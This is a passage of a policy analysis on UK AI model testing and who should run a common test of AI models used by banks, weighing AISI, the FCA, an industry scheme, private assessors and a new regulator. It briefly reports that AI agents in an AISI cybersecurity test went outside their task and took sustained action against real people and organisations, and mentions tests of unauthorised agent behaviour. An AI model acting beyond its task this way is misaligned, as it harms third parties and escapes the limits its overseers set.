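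The White House and Anthropic were both obstacles. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Britain had no legal power to require it to do so in either case.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A developer could easily release a model in that time, though a bank takes much longer to validate one.

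In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

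The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Even with access to a model, AISI might find a serious fault and the company could still release it.

These limits would matter less for a test of everyday quality. AISI needs to see a model before the public does, and perhaps with some safeguards switched off, to find out whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. But a tester could measure how well a model flags customers in difficulty by buying the same service that banks buy, on the day it goes on sale. The White House could not have stopped that test by delaying early access, though the tester would still need the supplier's help to learn exactly which version it had tested and when that version would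 change.

### What a bank or hospital can use now

The table covers the AISI outputs that seem most relevant to a regulated organisation in December 2026.

| AISI output | What it is good for today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Running and recording an organisation's own tests | The organisation must supply the cases, the scoring rule and the pass mark |
| A statistical method for assessing AI graders | Checking whether an automatic grader is reliable enough to use | Someone has to choose and mark suitable examples |
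| HiBayES, a statistical tool for evaluations | Estimating uncertainty when a test has many models, tasks and reruns | A simple formula will do for most small tests |
| RealityTest | Checking whether a customer chatbot admits to being an AI when asked | It does not test whether the chatbot's other answers are right |
| Attacks on safeguards | Deciding how far to trust a supplier's filters | The results may not apply to the buyer's own set-up |
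| Tests of unauthorised behaviour | Limiting what AI agents may do on a company's network | AISI ran the GPT-6 Astra test in simulations |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Showing a board how fast AI is changing | The figures are a year old and don't help compare products |

The bank already has the messages, the labels and a pass mark, so it should start with Inspect. Someone who can program might need a few days to set up the first test, including time to read some replies and check the scorer. After that, rerunning it every week would take little work.

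A hospital could use Inspect to test software that summarises consultations, but it would need more help from clinicians. They would have to mark a sample of summaries for errors such as a missing allergy, an invented symptom or a wrong dose, and then check the automatic grader against their marks. The hospital should also find out where the data will go. Inspect can run on the hospital's own computers, but if the model runs on a supplier's servers, the test will send patients' records there.

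AISI's security findings are more useful to an organisation's IT department than to the team that checks accuracy. If a bank lets AI agents write or install software, the GPT-6 Astra result is a good reason to limit what those agents can access. AISI's own incident is a warning to anyone who tests agents. For example, a bank testing an agent that can send letters should make sure that no letter can reach a real customer.

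The message-flagging assistant can't send anything, and customers have little reason to trick it, so attacks on safeguards are a smaller concern. Strong safeguards could even cause errors. If a customer mentions debt and suicide in the same message, the model might not process it, and the bank's software might treat the missing answer as "no difficulty". The bank should include some messages like this in its own test, since a model that did well in AISI's tests could still fail these customers.

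## Who should run a common test of AI models

In early 2026 Harriet Rees proposed common tests for the general-purpose AI models that banks use. Rees is chief information officer of Starling Bank, and she is also a government "champion" for AI in finance and co-chair of the Bank of England's AI task force. She called AISI the "most obvious body" to run the tests, although it does not test how well models handle ordinary work in a bank. The government ruled AISI out within weeks, and nobody appears to have set up an alternative since.

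A House of Lords committee had already asked for something similar in 2024, when it called for "accredited standards and common auditing methods", according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

### From Starling's proposal to an industry scheme

Rees took her idea for a common test to Ollie Ilott, the government's director-general for AI, in early March. According to Retail Banker International, she argued that each bank does its own checks but no independent body has looked at the models, most of which come from American companies. She said a common test would be a "fail-safe" on top of those checks. She did not want a financial regulator to run it, because firms far outside finance use the same models. By her account, the meeting went well and the officials agreed that no such test existed.

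The *Financial Times* reported the proposal in April. A government spokesperson told the paper that AISI focused on frontier AI security research and that the government was "not exploring expanding its remit into assurance" and was not considering having it test third-party models. AISI spends much of its time testing models built by outside companies, so the spokesperson presumably meant testing them on behalf of buyers. The Bank of England declined to comment.

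The refusal fits the way ministers divide the work. When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in 2025, he told the UK Parliament that his department dealt with bias and assurance elsewhere. In May 2026 Narayan described three efforts to MPs: expertise inside government at AISI, a wider assurance sector, and regulation at the point of use. Under that division, private assurance firms and a bank's regulators would check whether the bank's AI assistant works.

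The Financial Services AI Adoption Plan, which Rees co-wrote, followed in July and proposed a different approach. Its sixth recommendation is a voluntary, industry-led scheme for checking outside suppliers of AI. A qualified assessor or a central body would examine a supplier against agreed standards on matters such as transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection. The UK government says regulators might then accept the certificate as evidence of "baseline due diligence" by any bank that uses the model. Each bank would still have to manage the risks of its own use.

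The plan gives AISI no part in this scheme, though it suggests that AISI help a taskforce on AI risks that cross several sectors. It names the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption, as a possible supporter of the scheme. It rates the recommendation medium priority, below both a review of AI models that give financial advice and the use of existing powers over critical suppliers.

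The plan calls for standards as soon as possible, starting from the assessments firms already use. This is quick, but it could make banks' current practices the standard, including monitoring that the PRA considers too infrequent.

None of the government, the regulators or the industry appeared to have published a response to the recommendation by 5 December 2026. In October ministers announced a new role for AISI in technical standards, but it concerns the companies that build the most advanced models, so it does not reverse the answer Rees got in April.

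### What the scheme would copy

The plan compares its scheme to SOC 2, a type of audit report that many cloud companies give their customers. An accountancy firm examines the company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls on matters such as availability and privacy. In the more demanding version, the accountants check how the controls worked over several months, not just on one day.

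SOC 2 reports list the controls that the customer must operate for the supplier's own controls to work, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The same approach would suit AI well. A report on a language model could list what a bank must do, such as using a specific dated version and sending any message the model refuses to process to a member of staff.

But SOC 2 is mainly about whether controls exist and operate. If the banks copied it closely, they would get good evidence about a supplier's security and record-keeping, but little about how well its model interprets a worried customer's message. The plan lists reliability as an example standard but doesn't define it. What the scheme tests will depend largely on whether the people who write it take reliability to mean a service that rarely breaks down or a model that rarely gets the answer wrong.

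### How much work it would save

The plan's main argument for the scheme is that it would reduce duplicated work. Suppose 30 banks each spend 60 working days validating an assistant from the same supplier, 25 of them on the supplier and the model in general and 35 on the bank's own use. Together, they spend 750 days on the general part. If one assessor did that part in 100 days, and each bank needed 5 days to read the report and check that it applied, the total for that part would fall to 250 days.

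The banks would save 500 days, or 28% of the 1,800 they spend in total. Each bank saves 20 days and the assessment takes 100, so the scheme breaks even once five banks use the same model. The most popular models would easily reach that number. But a small supplier with two bank customers might find nobody willing to fund its assessment, and banks might then move towards the few suppliers that have certificates. The plan warns that British banks already depend on a small number of global AI and cloud companies.

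A model also has to be certified while it is still on sale. If certification took six months to a year, as it did on average under the Common Criteria, a model sold for 16 months would have only four to ten months left, and each bank would still have to test the model for its own use. A common tester would therefore have to report within weeks, which probably rules out the more elaborate kinds of certification.

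Comparable results may be more valuable than the time saved. If one tester ran every model with the same questions, settings and scoring rule, a bank could compare two suppliers' scores without working out how each supplier produced its score. At present, a bank must run the test itself to make that comparison.

### What a certificate would replace in the bank's checks

If the scheme existed and the model behind the message-flagging assistant had a certificate, the bank could drop some of its checks and shorten others, but it would have to keep the rest.

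| The bank's check | Could the certificate replace it? | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's security and data protection | Mostly | Confirm that the certificate covers the service and location it buys |
| Records of the model's development, limits and versions | Mostly | Match the certified version and settings to its own |
| Whether answers change on a rerun or with new wording | Partly | Rerun and reword a sample of its own customers' messages |
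| Unequal treatment of groups of customers | Partly | Compare recall between groups, including people who write in a second language |
| How many struggling customers the assistant finds | No | Run its 1,000 labelled messages and apply its own pass mark |
| Whether staff reach those customers in time | No | Follow messages through to the phone call |
| Monitoring after launch | No | Run the fixed test set weekly and label fresh messages |
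| The decision to use the assistant | No | Get approval from the people accountable for it |

The fifth row matters most to customers. Suppose two banks' systems, A and B, run on the same certified model and differ only in how readily their instructions tell it to flag a message. Both banks hold the same certificate, but A finds 85 of every 100 struggling customers and B finds 55. Of the 200 such customers who write on an ordinary day, A misses 30 and B misses 90. No test of the model alone could reveal that difference.

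A report on the model would still help before that stage. A bank considering five models could rule out the ones that often change their answers or whose suppliers replace versions without notice, and then test the remaining two on its own messages. To narrow the list this way, the bank needs the full results, including the number of errors of each kind and the margin of error. A certificate that only records a pass would not show how the five models differ.

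After an update, the bank would have to check whether the certificate covers the new version. Even if it does, the new version could identify 70 struggling customers where the old one identified 85. The bank would still have to compare the two versions on its own messages, so the scheme would save it little work after each update.

### How a pass could mislead

People tend to assume a certificate means more than it does. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale. Bank staff know more than the general public, but an overworked validation team will still be tempted to treat "certified" as meaning "already tested".

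The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, published *Going pro?*. It draws on interviews between November 2024 and February 2025 with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards, or train and certify auditors. Fifteen people cannot represent an industry, and some of them sell the services they discussed. Those who do stand to gain from certificates, which makes their doubts about certificates more persuasive.

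They mainly doubted that a general standard could support a useful test. One, who works on certification, said it was "really difficult" to assure anything against a generic standard. Two assessors working in finance could interpret ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, quite differently. Others complained that an assessor can often check only whether a process exists, not how well the organisation carries it out, which matters more. Many of them feared that this yes-or-no checking would lead to what the report calls "compliance-washing".

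New York City's law on hiring software shows that a precise test can mislead too. Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit, in which the auditor calculates an impact ratio comparing the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. Interviewees objected that the ratio doesn't measure accuracy. If the bank's assistant missed half the struggling customers in every ethnic group, it would get a perfect ratio. Some interviewees still thought the law worthwhile because it made audits normal.

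One auditor suggested templates for common uses such as hiring, which assessors could adapt to similar cases, as a compromise between the general standard and the single number. A template for spotting customers in financial difficulty could define financial difficulty, describe the kinds of message a test must include, and specify which measures the tester reports. Banks could then compare their assistants as well as the underlying models. Agreeing on the definition of financial difficulty would probably take the most effort.

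Relying on a single tester also makes it more likely that a fault will go unnoticed. Suppose each bank's team has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault in a model. If thirty teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, which few single testers could match. But a bank that finds a fault today may tell nobody, and if none of them share what they find, on average only three of the thirty would know. A common tester with an even chance of finding the fault would warn all thirty banks half the time.

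A common test is better than thirty secret ones, provided that the banks keep checking models themselves and share what they find. The Adoption Plan's fifth recommendation, a voluntary store of AI incidents and near misses that leaves out the names of the firms involved, would help them share. It should start at the same time as the certificates, as a safeguard against errors in the common test.

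Suppliers might also cheat, since a certificate could be worth a lot of money to them. Groves and colleagues recall that Volkswagen fitted cars with software that improved their emissions results under test conditions. An AI supplier could similarly give the tester a better-resourced version of its service than customers get. The simplest defence is for the tester to open an ordinary customer account under another name. It would also have to keep its questions private and replace them regularly.

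### Five possible testers

As well as being independent, a common tester must know how to test AI, be able to examine the models, cost less than the work it saves, and be accountable for its mistakes. The table compares the main candidates.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Access to models | Who would probably pay | Who it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Independent of banks, but works closely with developers | Strong on testing, little on banking | Early access, by agreement | Taxpayers | Ministers |
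| A financial regulator | High | Strong on banks and their customers, weaker on models | Powers over banks, few over developers | Financial firms, through fees | Parliament |
| An industry scheme | Limited, since banks want cheaper checks | Strong on how banks use AI | Through the banks' contracts | Banks or suppliers | Its members |
| Accredited private assessors | Depends on who hires them | Uneven, with no agreed qualification | Whatever the client allows | Whoever hires them | Clients and the accreditation body |
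| A new statutory regulator | High, if its funding is secure | Would have to recruit | Whatever Parliament grants | Taxpayers or developers | Parliament |

Rees had good reasons to think of AISI, which already has the testers and the software, and which suppliers respect. But its current assessments don't cover routine use in banking, as FStech notes, so running a common test would be a new kind of work for it.

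If a test took four people three weeks, and banks wanted results for 40 model versions a year, AISI would need about 11 full-time testers. That is roughly a tenth of its technical staff, at a time when ministers want it to watch for far graver dangers. Extra money could solve this, though AISI would be competing for the same scarce people.

AISI's relationship with developers is harder to fix. Companies show AISI their models before release voluntarily, and they might stop if it also published results that reduced their sales. A test of everyday quality doesn't need early access, so another body could run it without putting AISI's security work at risk. The government's refusal looks right on this point, although its spokesperson gave a weaker reason.

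Others disagree about whether AISI should regulate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for an independent technical body that supports outside assessors and does not regulate. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, wants to make AISI a regulator with enforcement powers. Both proposals focus on severe risks and would do little to help a bank that wants to know its AI assistant's recall.

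A financial regulator, the FCA, could run the test. It understands harm to customers better than the other candidates do, but it has fewer people who can test a model, and a hospital could not rely on its findings. If the medicines regulator then ran its own programme, regulators would duplicate each other's tests, as banks do now. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that many regulators already deal with AI harms and that no single body co-ordinates them.

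The regulator could also end up judging its own work. If the FCA approved a model and a bank's use of it then harmed customers, the FCA would have to investigate a failure it might have helped to cause.

Financial regulators will get some influence over AI companies by another route. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, putting it under the oversight of the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. The Adoption Plan gives high priority to assessing AI and cloud companies for designation. Designation deals with failures that could disrupt the financial system, such as a long outage or a security breach, but a model could fail to identify struggling customers without causing an outage.

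Banks could run the test through an industry scheme. They understand how the models are used better than anyone, and a large group of them could refuse to buy from a supplier that would not cooperate, which is an advantage when the tester has no legal powers. But the scheme's members would write the standard and benefit from cheaper validation, and they would suffer little of the harm when a customer goes without help. Debt charities and consumer groups would need seats on the body that sets the standard, and the plan does not mention them.

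The plan also leaves open who pays the assessor. If suppliers pay, each can look for the most lenient assessor. Banks have seen this problem in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. If an assessor charged £1,500 a day, a 100-day assessment would cost £150,000. Split among thirty banks, that is £5,000 each, so the banks could easily afford to hire the assessor themselves.

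### Assessors who are not ready yet

Private assessors could do the testing under any of these arrangements. The industry's value added was an estimated £1.01 billion in 2024, but the UK government acknowledges that independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the industry.

In its September 2025 assurance roadmap, the government considered three ways to raise the quality of third-party AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting whole firms. Officials chose to start with the professionals and regard the other two as longer-term goals, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. Accredited assessors for AI models would therefore come later. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, lists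 the obstacles to AI assurance as quality, skills shortages, access to information and the speed at which AI changes.

A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, did not begin work until June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, map the skills that assessors need and establish what information they need from clients. Certification of professionals would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK is a trade association whose members sell these services, yet its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that the demand exists, "but the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet". All three pieces of work were still under way in September, according to techUK's update *One year on*.

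Groves and colleagues found that assessors agree on the purpose of their work but not on what it should involve. Their interviewees thought an assessment team needed technical, legal and risk management skills, but described very different tests. Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and several said their own organisation was best placed to do so. The researchers warn that without a trusted public body, firms with other motives could take over the field.

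Demand is uncertain as well. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) identifies limits on both the supply of assurance and the demand for it. Banks may be more willing to buy it. Two of the *Going pro?* interviewees said assessors were finding most work in regulated industries, where companies are wary of risk. One wanted the government to make annual audits compulsory and give the industry a couple of years' notice. Most of the others did not expect regulation to drive the market, given the political mood at the time.

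### The case for a new regulator

Political opinion has since changed. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety that described ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Nobody has legal power to demand access to a model, verify a company's safety claims, make it report incidents or stop a release. A statutory regulator, separate from AISI, could hold those powers.

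Legal powers would solve the access problem. A regulator could require a supplier to disclose which version it had tested and warn customers before changing it, and the supplier could not stop cooperating after a bad result. The regulator could also move some responsibility away from banks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Under a voluntary scheme, a bank could buy a certified model, find a serious fault and still take all the blame, while the supplier cited its certificate in its defence.

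But a new regulator might not run the test that Rees wanted. The committee is concerned with the most capable models and dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator set up to prevent those dangers would have the same reasons as AISI to leave the testing of banking messages to someone else.

It would also take years. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain has announced no mandatory testing before release, and that the AI minister told Parliament in July only that legislation could eventually be part of the approach. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair in September that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration. In his October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and recalled that early laws to protect child factory workers achieved little until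 Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833. That inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and a regulator with strong powers but only a handful of testers would be in much the same position.

The first gap the committee identifies applies to the bank. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, with advice from researchers. A tester can find that an assistant misses 15 of 100 struggling customers, but no laboratory or accountancy firm has the authority to decide whether that is too many. For now, the bank's board decides. If there is to be a common limit, the FCA should set it after consulting the people affected.

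### The American plan

The United States is trying a system in which AI companies hire their own auditors. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

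Groves and colleagues call an auditor a second party if it is under contract to the company it examines and a third party if it is not. They consider third parties more independent. The distinction matters less if the auditor has strict standards to apply and can publish freely. The standards cover internal controls, so a good audit might show that OpenAI controls its models' development carefully, but a British bank would still learn nothing new about its assistant's recall.

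Other American proposals give the government more of the work:

- The FRONTIER bill in Congress would require annual independent audits of large developers, and make the very largest retain a licensed verification organisation, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The developer still retains the verifier, but would have to choose from a licensed group.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would have the government examine each developer itself. Accredited private verifiers could assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences.
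- The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, points out that there are only about five leading developers. At that scale, it argues, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

The institute also warns that the check would depend on the testing agency having enough staff, because the framework it examined would let a developer release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline. A British scheme would also have to choose between allowing and delaying a release whenever a supplier had a new model ready before the tester had finished with the last one.

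One public team could plausibly examine all the leading AI models, because only a handful of companies build them. But hundreds of British firms use those models in thousands of ways, too many for any public team to test.

### Dividing up the job

None of the five candidates does well on every criterion, but the job could be divided among several bodies. Writing the test, running it and deciding what a result means for a bank require different skills, and assigning them to different bodies would also limit the conflicts of interest.

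The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the natural choice to write the test method, though it is not one of the five. It already has a contract worth £10.5 million before VAT to run the Centre for AI Measurement, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The work includes researching evaluation and performance measures and helping companies validate new assurance products. NPL sells no AI, does not depend on early access to models, and wants the centre to become an "independent national resource". But the contract gives priority to highly capable systems, so the government might have to widen it to cover the cheaper models that many banks will use. AISI could contribute its software and statistical methods without running the test.

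Banks could then hire private assessors to run the test, with an accreditation body checking the assessors' competence. The FCA and the PRA would publish which of a bank's checks a good report can and cannot replace. The fear of false reassurance seems justified unless they clearly list the checks it cannot replace, but with that list the scheme could remove a good part of the repeated paperwork without weakening the tests that protect customers.

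Nobody knows yet whether one assessor working for many firms would find the faults that thirty separate teams find. A trial could help answer that before anyone builds a permanent scheme. Ten banks could commission one assessment of a model they all use, keep it sealed until each has finished its own validation, and then compare the findings. If the banks had found serious faults in the model that the assessor missed, the test would need more work. If the assessor had missed little except faults in the banks' own instructions, software and staffing, the banks could stop repeating the assessor's work.
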